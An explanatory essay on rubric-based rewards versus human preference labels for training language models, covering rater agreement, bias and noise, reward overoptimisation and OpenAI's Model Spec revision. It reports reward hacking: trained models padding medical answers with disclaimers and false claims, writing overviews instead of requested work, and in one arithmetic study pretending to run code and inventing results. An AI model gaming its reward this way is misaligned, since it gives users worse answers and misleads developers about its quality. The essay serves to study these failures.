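In medical training, a checklist is a common alternative to a "global" rating of the whole performance. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* found that the checklist was the least reliable of three formats, which it describes as consistent with many years of research in other fields. In a small study of surgical training, *A validated high-fidelity synthetic model for internal mammary vessel preparation*, the checklist had a reliability of 0.58, compared with 0.82 for a global scale.

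The results in *Ready to run the wards?* were more mixed. Checklists produced more agreement between examiners on physical examinations (0.57 against 0.44) and slightly more on presenting a case, while global ratings produced more on taking a patient's history (0.45 against 0.34) and slightly more on inserting a drip (0.88 against 0.83). Agreement depended more on the task than on the format, since it was high for inserting a drip and low for history-taking with both methods.

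### Is there a fair comparison with preference labels?

Experts often agree on preferences at least as well as they agree on criteria. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts chose the better report in each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. HealthBench's doctors, using written criteria, agreed more often (77.5%) but less after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.36). Agreement on the reports also varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts.

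These figures can't settle whether written criteria increase agreement, because the people, subjects and answers were all different. A fair test would have the same experts judge the same answers with and without written criteria, and include enough overlap between experts to measure agreement. It would also compare the resulting rankings, since a rubric can rank two answers correctly even if graders disagree on several of its criteria.

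Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this. They recruited 51 lawyers to judge documents for 30 legal tasks, using an expert-written rubric for some tasks and choosing between pairs of documents for others. The rubric scores had a reliability of 0.44, based on 206 documents that more than one lawyer had scored. When choosing between pairs, a lawyer agreed with the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The two numbers measure different things. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, and only three pairs came up more than once, so the second figure reflects agreement about levels of quality rather than particular documents.

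### Agreeing on the wrong thing

The lawyers' experiment is a better test of whether the judgments were right. Yang and colleagues had a language model write each document at three levels of quality (excellent, good and intermediate). Lawyers comparing two versions picked the one meant to be better 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked that version higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half, although scoring a document took more than twice as long as comparing a pair. On individual criteria, about three-quarters of comparisons between quality levels were ties, which means that much of the rubric did not separate good work from mediocre.

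The version meant to be excellent was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones, the share of lawyers who preferred the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Some of the original preference for the excellent version was therefore probably a shared preference for length. Raters who share a bias will agree with one another, so a high kappa is not enough to show that their judgment is good.

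Written criteria can produce the same false reassurance. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of legal and financial reasoning, a second expert marked every criterion in each finished rubric "agree" or "disagree". The experts agreed on 93.9% of the criteria. This is good evidence that the criteria were sensible, but a reviewer working through a list may not notice what it omits, such as the child's age in the fever rubric.

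## How does a mistake in a criterion differ from a mistake in a label?

Asking a few more lawyers helps a great deal if each makes different slips, but it won't correct a mistake they all share, such as favouring longer documents. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, call shared error "bias" and scattered error "noise". In their example of teams at a shooting arcade, when a team's shots all land off target in the same place, the next shot will probably land there too.

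Preference labels contain a lot of noise and some bias. A criterion is one sentence that a grader applies unchanged to every answer, so a mistake in it adds bias but no noise.

### Noise averages out and bias does not

A simple model, meant only as an illustration, shows what this difference costs. Suppose every answer has a true quality between 0 and 1, and its score is the average of *n* judgments. Each judgment equals the true quality plus a bias *b*, which all the judges share, plus random noise with standard deviation *σ*. The noise has an average of zero and differs independently from judge to judge, so averaging *n* judgments divides its variance by *n*. The expected squared error of the score is then:

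$$E = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

In Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, Kahneman calls the basic form of this equation trivial but extremely important. He suspects that noise is often the larger source of error.

| Source of the score | Bias | Noise in one judgment | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 16 labels | 0 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
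| 16 labels from people with a shared bias | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 100 labels from people with a shared bias | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0116 |
| A criterion, graded any number of times | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |

If the labellers have no shared bias, 16 labels per item bring their mean squared error down to 0.01. A criterion with a bias of 0.1 has the same error from the first grading, and repeated grading never lowers it, so a 17th label would make the labellers more accurate than the criterion. But if the labellers also share a bias of 0.1, their error stays above 0.01 however many of them the developer hires, so they never become more accurate than the criterion.

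Few developers collect 16 labels per item. NVIDIA collected three to five for each item in HelpSteer3-Preference. In the model used here, three unbiased labels leave an error of 0.053, five times that of the flawed criterion. This comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of labels, because a reward model also averages out noise across many similar items.

Labellers probably share some biases. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the conditions in which raters work can push their preferences in the same direction, for example by raising the chance of choosing a given answer from 50% to 53%. A reward model would learn that shift as if it were a real preference, and more data would not reliably remove it. The argument draws on research into other kinds of machine learning, so it gives a reason to expect the problem in preference labels but doesn't measure its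 size.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) seems to suggest the opposite. When its researchers shifted ratings systematically, their reward model's accuracy on a standard test stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% on clean data. Heavy random corruption did far more damage, probably because a shift that affects all answers alike hardly changes their order. The same holds for criteria. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, shows that if a grader wrongly passes every kind of bad answer at the same rate, the error cancels out when the training algorithm subtracts the group's average. The harmful biases favour some answers over others, as the ban on mentioning aspirin does when it penalises answers that warn against it.

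Real graders also add noise, which a longer rubric can reduce. By a rule of thumb in *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), independent grading noise shrinks as the effective number of criteria grows. This number is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, or about 3.5 for the four-item fever rubric, with its weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8. Adding graders helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, used as judges, provide only about as much independent information as two votes.

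### How far one mistake reaches

A labeller who misjudges one answer about a fever gets one comparison wrong among thousands. A badly worded aspirin criterion affects every answer the model gives to that prompt. OpenAI's rule that an ideal soft refusal contains no links or phone numbers affects every prompt that calls for a soft refusal.

| Form of human input | Human decisions in one example | Reach of one mistake |
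|---|---|---|
| Constitution | About ten principles (Bai and colleagues) | Every comparison that uses the principle |
| Shared rule | 21 criteria and 518 hand-labelled answers (Mu and colleagues) | Every answer to every prompt of the relevant type |
| Per-prompt criterion | 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations (HealthBench) | Every answer sampled for one prompt |
| Preference label | More than 23,000 safety ratings (Mu and colleagues) | One answer or comparison |

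As the number of decisions falls, each one matters more, but developers can also spend longer on it. A researcher who works for eight hours on a rule that covers 6,700 prompts spends about four seconds per prompt, less than a labeller would need to read one answer.

The table understates how far some labelling mistakes reach. Labellers follow written instructions, and a gap in those instructions can affect all their labels, as happened with OpenAI's safety data. Sparrow used 23 written rules and more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people, so a badly worded rule could have misled everyone who judged conversations against it.

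Mistakes in per-prompt rubrics may partly cancel out across a training run if they are unsystematic. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a study of rubric rewards for coding agents, averaging over *B* groups of answers shrinks the unsystematic part of the rubrics' error by a factor of √*B* but does not reduce consistent bias. If thousands of doctors each forget something different, the model may still learn good general habits. If one language model writes all the rubrics and usually treats impossible requests as feasible, as the rubric writers in RubricBench sometimes did, the same mistake will recur throughout the data. The default weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in some 40,000 rubrics also worked like a shared rule.

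A reward can even affect a model's answers to prompts it was never applied to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company examined, this reward scored answers with creature words higher. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". As creature words became more common in answers with the personality, they also increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without it, and some of the affected answers entered the training data for later models. OpenAI does not say whether the reward came from written criteria or from labels, and either could have had this effect.

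### Why training makes a small bias larger

In the squared-error model, the set of answers is fixed, but training changes it. Suppose 2% of a language model's answers contain a phrase that earns 0.5 undeserved points. The average score is then 0.01 too high, which a developer might reasonably ignore. But training makes high-scoring answers more common. If 90% of answers come to contain the phrase, the average score is 0.45 too high, even though the criterion and the grader haven't changed.

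Rewards trained on labels have the same fault, and researchers measured it there first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores and checked the results with the large model. The large model's score, which they treated as the true score, rose and then fell, while the score being optimised kept rising.

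One of their methods was to sample many answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score followed a simple curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's original behaviour, *α* is the initial rate of improvement, and *β* is the strength of the effect that eventually reverses it. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the true score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and falls back to zero when *d* is 4. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in the formula. Larger reward models and more labels made the decline milder. A penalty for moving away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

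Gao and colleagues also separate noise from bias. If a reward's only fault were well-behaved random noise, the true score would keep rising with the measured one, just more slowly. If the variance of the noise were a quarter of the variance in true quality, for example, 80% of the apparent improvement would be real. But the true score fell, so such noise can't be the full explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

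Collecting more labels helps only slowly. In a larger version of the experiment, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of that law, doubling the improvement available from 100 comparisons would take 100 million comparisons. The pattern held when noise had flipped about a third of the labels.

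Both experiments used a reward model in place of human labellers, so neither measures the gap between what labellers choose and what they really want. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Written criteria can be used without a reward model trained on labels, which avoids the fault these experiments measured. But there is also a gap between what the criteria's author wrote and what the author wanted, and training can exploit that too.

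Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested whether the kind of error matters more than its frequency. They trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with deliberate faults. Random mistakes only delayed learning. The researchers then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, stalled at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when it was "python". "Certainly" did less harm because the model still worked through the sum. To include "python", the model wrote code, pretended to run it and made up the result.

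The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the checker accepted near misses both above and below the right answer, and learning stalled. When it accepted them on only one side, it made fewer mistakes at first, but the trained models did worse because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Wrongly rejecting good answers was less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving at arithmetic, which is a good outcome if only the sum matters. A model trained on the fever rubric could similarly recover from the faulty aspirin criterion by never mentioning aspirin, but parents would lose a useful warning.

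These were arithmetic problems with artificial faults, and Egashira and colleagues leave rubric rewards to future work. The studies that Gupta and Joshi survey support the same conclusion, with some exceptions. One model scored 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% without errors, but another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

This limits what a developer can learn by testing a criterion before training. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends on how accurate the reward is among the best answers, rather than on its average error. Those answers may be rare or absent in that test.

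### Experts choose well and combine badly

Psychologists compared fixed formulas with expert judgment long before anyone trained a language model. In 1979 Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed 25 years of this research. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that teaching staff gave the same students later. A formula that gave equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. It even beat a formula with statistically fitted weights, which reached 0.38 on new data. (The committee's figure is shaky, since it covers only 23 of the 111 students.)

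Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing what to look at but bad at combining the information. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did.

The best argument for rubrics from outside machine learning is probably that doctors can choose the criteria and a formula can combine them. Dawes found that the exact weights matter little as long as each has the right sign, which helps to explain why Gunjal and colleagues could remove the importance labels from their rubrics without doing harm.

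But Gunjal and colleagues got their best results when a language model combined the criteria, a step Dawes would give to a formula. His formulas had inputs that were easier to combine, since higher grades are a good sign whatever the test scores. Mentioning aspirin, by contrast, is bad if a response recommends it and good if it warns against it. Dawes also compared his formulas with human experts, and a language model may be better than they were at combining information. Finally, the Oregon students couldn't rewrite their records to suit the formula, while a model in training adapts to its reward with every update.

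Fixed criteria don't guarantee consistent judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials in which clinicians used structured criteria to diagnose major depression, yet their agreement had a kappa of only 0.28.

### The case for errors that people can read

Dawes mentions a hospital that stopped using a diagnostic formula because it made "obvious errors", although no clinician had ever matched its accuracy. The clinicians made more mistakes, but theirs were harder to see. Being able to see a mistake is an advantage if someone corrects it, and this is the main argument for criteria that people can read. A developer can correct the bad aspirin criterion by rewording one sentence, without collecting new labels.

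Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, provide the strongest evidence for this argument. They used a language model to turn Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 separately scored rubric items, and selected 89 relevant to their experiments. They then fitted weights so that the weighted sum matched a language model's rankings of sample answers. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, so an answer scored higher for deferring to the user's opinion. The researchers changed that weight to a penalty, and the models they trained became much less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of the training data.

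Another experiment used preference labels with a deliberate gender bias. Ordinary reward models reproduced most of the bias, while the rubric-based reward reproduced much less because it could learn only from the behaviours on its list. Ordinary reward models have no such list to inspect, so Bharadwaj and colleagues had to test them with rewritten answers to look for biases.

Gaebler and colleagues trained their models to imitate the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set. This gives a model less opportunity to exploit a faulty criterion than reinforcement learning does, so the corrections might not work as well in a full training run.

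Written criteria can also make a dispute easier to settle. Dawes describes an argument in Denver in 1974 over which bullets the police should use. Each side defended a particular bullet, mixing questions of policy with questions of ballistics. Researchers asked the policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on stopping power, risk of serious injury and danger to bystanders. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should count, so the researchers weighted them equally. The bullet chosen this way had more stopping power than the one then in use and was less likely to cause injury, and the city council accepted it. Votes for one bullet or another would not have shown that such a compromise existed.

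But people can inspect only what someone has written down. Gaebler and colleagues tried to cover a wide range of behaviour because changing one weight can shift behaviour that no item measures. The instructions for OpenAI's Nerdy personality called for "playful use of language" and did not mention goblins. OpenAI's researchers found the problem by comparing the scores of answers with and without creature words such as "goblin", but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Dawes similarly argues that formulas cannot replace an expert in deciding "what to look for".

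## What happens when the criteria leave something out?

When training improves the qualities a rubric lists, the ones it leaves out often get worse. If they stayed the same, the gaps in the rubric would do little harm. An answer about fever that ignored the child's age before training would still ignore it afterwards, but it would be better in other ways. Economists explained why omitted qualities often suffer, and they did so long before anyone trained a language model on a rubric.

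### Paying for part of a job

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom study an employer who can measure only some of what a worker does. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers objected that they would have to drill the tested skills and neglect things like curiosity and creative thinking.

In a simple version of the model, the worker has two tasks and the employer can measure only the first:

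$$\text{pay} = \beta + \alpha x_1$$

Here *β* is a fixed wage, *x*<sub>1</sub> is the measured output on the first task and *α* is the bonus per unit. An hour on either task takes the same effort, but only an hour on the first raises the worker's pay, so any bonus pulls every hour away from the second. Without a bonus, the worker has no reason to favour either task, and Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a flat wage and divide it as the employer asks. If the first task is worthless unless the worker also does the second, the best contract of this form pays no bonus, even for the task that the employer can measure.

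This result depends on the two tasks competing for the worker's attention. If effort on one made the other easier, a bonus for the first would improve both.

The comparison with a language model is loose, since a model doesn't get tired or earn a wage. The closest equivalent to unpaid effort is the model's habits from before rubric training, such as keeping to the question. A rubric that lists medical facts doesn't reward those habits, so they may fade if the model can meet more criteria without them. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model partly protects them, but it also limits the improvements the developer wants.

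### How far can an incomplete list go wrong?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell model a machine that optimises an incomplete list of what people value. People in the model always prefer more of each of several attributes of the world, but the machine's reward includes only some of them. Because the attributes draw on limited resources, the machine eventually reaches a point where it can increase one only by reducing another. It then reduces the attributes missing from its reward, because doing so doesn't lower its reward. They work out the conditions under which the true value of the outcome to people then falls without limit.

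An invented example shows why the conditions matter. Suppose an answer has a quality *a* that the criteria include and a quality *b* that they omit, and *a* + *b* = 1, so more of one means less of the other. The reward depends only on *a* and rises with it. The last two columns give the answer's true value under two assumptions about how much people mind losing *b*.

| Listed quality *a* | Omitted quality *b* | True value if ln *a* + ln *b* | True value if √*a* + √*b* |
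|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −1.83 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.39 | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −1.83 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −4.62 | 1.09 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 1.01 |

In both columns the true value rises at first, because the original answer had too little of *a*, and then falls while the reward keeps rising. Gao and colleagues found a similar curve with reward models trained on labels. With logarithms, the last traces of *b* are so valuable that losing them lowers the true value without limit. With square roots, the true value never drops below 1, so an incomplete list does limited damage. Medical accuracy may be more like the logarithmic case, since one false statement about a newborn could be fatal, and conciseness more like the square-root case, since an answer can be three times too long and still be useful.

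Real training runs stop long before they reach the extremes in the theory. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest limiting the damage by having the reward discourage changes to attributes it doesn't mention, or by having people revise the reward as optimisation proceeds.

### Criteria that nobody thinks of in advance

These models assume that a complete list exists, even if the reward contains only part of it. D. Royce Sadler, an assessment researcher, doubts that anyone could write one. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009), he describes teachers whose marks on separate criteria don't add up to their judgment of the whole work. An essay may do well on every criterion and still be mediocre. A teacher may also notice something important that the list omits, and must then either ignore it or break the promise to grade by the published criteria.

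Sadler's earlier work on assessment explains how such gaps arise. A competent judge has some criteria consciously in mind, which Sadler calls manifest, and many more that are latent and come to mind only when a piece of work violates them. For example, someone grading answers to a parent's question about fever probably wouldn't think to check that they are in the parent's language until they saw an answer that wasn't. Adding that criterion to the rubric would fix that problem, but there is no obvious limit to the number of latent criteria.

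Sadler argues from grading practice rather than an experiment, and unaided judgment has faults too. For example, length swayed the lawyers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. But Sadler's argument suggests that lists of criteria will cover what good work contains more completely than how work can go wrong, because most faults come to mind only when someone sees them.

### A higher score and a worse answer

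Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens in a real training run. They work at Scale AI, and several also co-wrote *Rubrics as Rewards*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions, using a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts as the reward.

Some of their runs used a weak grader that often marked criteria as met when they weren't. To separate that problem from faults in the rubrics, they also trained with a strong grader, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Its verdicts matched the majority verdict of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 92% of medical criteria.

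The three leading models then judged the trained model's answers against the original model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%.

The judges also rated five qualities and overall quality from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubric. The last column gives the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts from HealthBench.

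| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

The trained model's answers averaged 5,778 characters, nearly three times the original model's 2,086. They covered more of what the judges wanted, but the judges also found more errors and more material the user hadn't asked for.

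Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. They had a language model sort nearly 13,000 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these concern facts, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X", while others concern disclaimers or style. Criteria that reward an answer for avoiding something, such as a false statement, carried 8.6%. In HealthBench, whose rubrics physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%.

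During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met, weighted by importance, rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Yet the judges rated the trained model's answers as slightly less safe, because a standard warning easily earns points but doesn't make the rest of the answer safer.

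### When a false paragraph pays

The fever rubric from earlier shows how the incentive works. Suppose an answer lists the urgent signs, sets the dose by weight and avoids aspirin, but doesn't suggest fluids. It scores 2.5 out of 2.8, or 0.89. The model then adds: "Offer drinks often. A child who is drinking well cannot have a serious infection."

The first sentence meets the optional criterion, which raises the score to 1.00. The second sentence is false and could persuade a parent to stay at home with a seriously ill child, but it does not lower the score because no criterion covers it. A grader that applied the criteria perfectly would give the same score. Training would then make the longer answer more likely, including its false sentence.

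Now suppose the rubric's author adds a fifth criterion, "The answer contains no false medical statements", with weight *w*:

$$\text{without the paragraph: } \frac{2.5 + w}{2.8 + w} \qquad\qquad \text{with the paragraph: } \frac{2.8}{2.8 + w}$$

The original answer scores higher if *w* exceeds 0.3, the value of the optional criterion. When *w* is 1.0, the original scores 0.92 and the other answer scores 0.74. This assumes that the grader always spots the false statement. If it does so only half the time, *w* must exceed 0.6 for the paragraph to lose points on average.

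Another weakness of a yes-or-no accuracy criterion is that an answer can fail it only once. After the first false statement, further ones lose no more points, but each new paragraph can still earn points on other criteria. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, criteria that require the grader to check whether an answer is true carried 3.6% of the weight, roughly that of one average criterion, since each prompt had about 26. An answer that failed such a criterion could gain more than it lost by including two more of the listed facts.

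### How far to trust the result

Language models generated the training rubrics automatically, so the imbalance may partly reflect how models write rubrics. The results on HealthBench prompts partly support this. The judges' overall rating fell by only 0.24 points on those prompts, and the judges without a rubric chose the original model on about 57% of the prompts where both comparisons produced a clear winner. But those figures come from the same trained model answering different questions. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on physicians' rubrics, so they can't show whether those better-balanced rubrics would have prevented the decline.

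They also ran each training set-up only once, for lack of computing power, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs. The judges' preference for the original model is probably not due to chance, because it appeared in all four main experiments, which covered medicine and science with a weak and a strong grader. The size of the effect varied widely. In science with the strong grader, overall quality fell by only 0.31 points and the trained model won 37.6% of comparisons. All four experiments used a model with 7 billion parameters, and the team trained larger models only to study grading errors.

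The explanation is less certain than the result. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were false did not rise with the inclusion score (−0.01). On this evidence, the inclusion criteria made the model write more without making each claim more likely to be false.

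This matters for the drop in factual correctness because the judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of errors. One or two incorrect claims meant a 5, and three or four meant a 3. Suppose one claim in 20 is wrong. An answer with 20 claims then has one error and gets a 5, while an answer with 60 claims has three errors and gets a 3, even though the error rate is the same. Three false statements are probably worse for a parent than one, but a developer who read only the ratings might conclude that the model had lost some medical knowledge.

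One of the paper's results is also some evidence against a decline in accuracy. A few criteria required the judges to check whether an answer was true, and the trained model met slightly more of these than the original did (39.1% against 36.2%). But some of these criteria may cover only part of an answer, so errors in the rest of it wouldn't count.

The judges who saw no rubric are the weakest part of the comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues call these judges "rubric-free", but the judges' instructions defined the five qualities in the table and said that a long list with several errors should score lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. In effect, the judges used a generic rubric that penalises padding. The large drop in conciseness is strong evidence that the answers became padded by that standard. It is weaker evidence about what patients or doctors would prefer, and people often favour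 longer answers, sometimes for bad reasons.

No people took part in that comparison. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the three judges against medical and scientific experts, but only on whether an answer met a given criterion. The finding that the trained model was worse overall therefore depends on holistic judgment by language models, the method that rubrics were meant to improve on. The three judges came from different companies and each preferred the original model on 68 to 73% of prompts, so a quirk of one judge is an unlikely explanation, though they may share a bias.

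The trained model's score on HealthBench's own rubrics rose from 21% to 31%, but Mahmoud and colleagues' judges rated overall quality slightly lower on the same benchmark's prompts. Elsewhere in the paper, Mahmoud and colleagues treat a rising HealthBench score as a sign of real improvement. Gunjal and colleagues, Li and colleagues and Tkachenko and colleagues also used HealthBench scores as evidence for their rubrics. If the judges are right, those results need to be re-examined, because a test that mostly rewards inclusion will tend to favour models trained to include more, whether or not their answers are better to read.

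### Overviews instead of answers

A similar failure had already appeared in 2025, in early trials of training on checklists. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* describes models that sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. Someone who asked for a short story might have received a description of its plot, characters and themes. A grader with a checklist of those elements could find them all in the overview.

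The checklists were based on faults in answers from four small models, so they could cover only faults that appeared in those answers. If those models rarely wrote overviews, there was no reason to include a rule against them, and they became common only when training began to reward them.

The researchers then wrote one "universal requirement" and added it to every checklist with the maximum importance of 100. To meet it, an answer must address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information, and in a tone that suits the context. This breaks their rule that each requirement should cover a single aspect of quality. It works more like the holistic judgment that checklists were supposed to replace, and the researchers wrote it after reading the outputs and seeing that they were wrong. They don't report how often the overviews appeared or whether the extra requirement eliminated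 them.

### Would more warnings help?

If too few criteria penalise faults, adding more may not help. The only direct evidence so far is the pitfall experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. In the first version of their paper, the trained model scored slightly higher on HealthBench without the pitfalls (38.4%) than with them (37.2%).

The model-written pitfalls may have been poor, as Gunjal and colleagues suspect. The experiment may also have hidden a benefit. The grader's single overall score could reflect faults that no criterion mentioned, and HealthBench, which mostly rewards inclusion, may not have measured much of the harm that good pitfalls prevent.

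A better experiment would use a weighted sum, vary the share of weight on avoidance criteria, and have people judge the resulting answers. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding targeted negative criteria as next steps. Until someone runs that experiment, their explanation for the decline in quality is plausible but untested.

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues thought that criteria people can read might be "harder for models to exploit than opaque learned scores", though they acknowledged that they had run no controlled tests of reward hacking. Models have since exploited explicit criteria in the experiments above, even with a strong grader. Neither experiment measured whether a conventional reward model would have been easier to exploit, so the comparison remains open. Readable criteria did make the problem easier to diagnose, because Mahmoud and colleagues could sort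 the criteria, add up the weights and propose a cause. That would be much harder with a reward model that returns a single number.

### Fewer rules and more judgment

The checklist researchers dealt with a gap by adding a rule. OpenAI took the opposite approach with its Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style, and that style should now adapt to what people prefer.

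OpenAI asks models to use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, and warns in the new text that a model following instructions only literally will fail in cases nobody anticipated. It also warns against the opposite mistake, privately deciding what someone "really" wants and overriding their choice.

OpenAI had already written in March that some of its rules existed to make up for models' limited intelligence, and that this was becoming less necessary. For example, it once told models to show their working on hard calculations, but newer models learned to do this through reinforcement learning. Still, OpenAI did not conclude that a few broad goals would be enough. It argued that if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests a model should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself.

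OpenAI therefore kept explicit rules in the revision where it thinks a mistake would be most serious. The firm safety boundaries and some stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively, remain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that users and developers can change most of the other rules, and that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with this balance.

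OpenAI may still train models on written criteria. The Model Spec describes the behaviour the company wants but leaves out the details of how it trains for it. OpenAI says it is exploring new methods for teaching the five values, but it hasn't yet published results, and it acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document. Any such method still needs a way to tell good judgment from bad, whether through people, a model's overall verdict or another set of criteria.

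The change may also be smaller than it looks. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice, with principles and rules of action still at the centre. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. He also objects to some of the cuts. OpenAI removed or reduced whole sections headed "love humanity" and "be curious" as part of its style guidance, but Mowshowitz doesn't regard loving humanity as a matter of style and would have given it a higher priority. If he is right, OpenAI left out something important while trying to rely less on detailed rules.

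## What happens when a grader reads a criterion differently from its author?

A rubric can cover everything that matters and still reward the wrong answers if the grader and the author understand a criterion differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) used workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK to develop a rubric for AI-generated pictures of a guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. One criterion is "The body must have sections that are a white color." A cane with a single white section passes if "sections" means "some part of it", but fails if the plural means at least two. The looser reading is presumably the intended one, because the participants mainly wanted the cane to look usable and not be mistaken for a sighted person's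 walking stick.

If a grader rejected the cane with one white section, the criterion's author might call that a grading error because any sensible reader would have passed it, or might concede that the plural was careless and the wording was at fault. An author who had never pictured such a cane would have had no intention about it, and would have to decide only after seeing the verdict whether it should pass.

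Johnson and colleagues came close to running this test. They wrote rubrics for six objects, including a braille notetaker and a racing boat from Kerala in India. For each object, the researcher who led the rubric's writing and OpenAI's GPT-4o both marked 50 generated images. They agreed 98% of the time on whether a cane was white, so the ambiguous plural did little harm.

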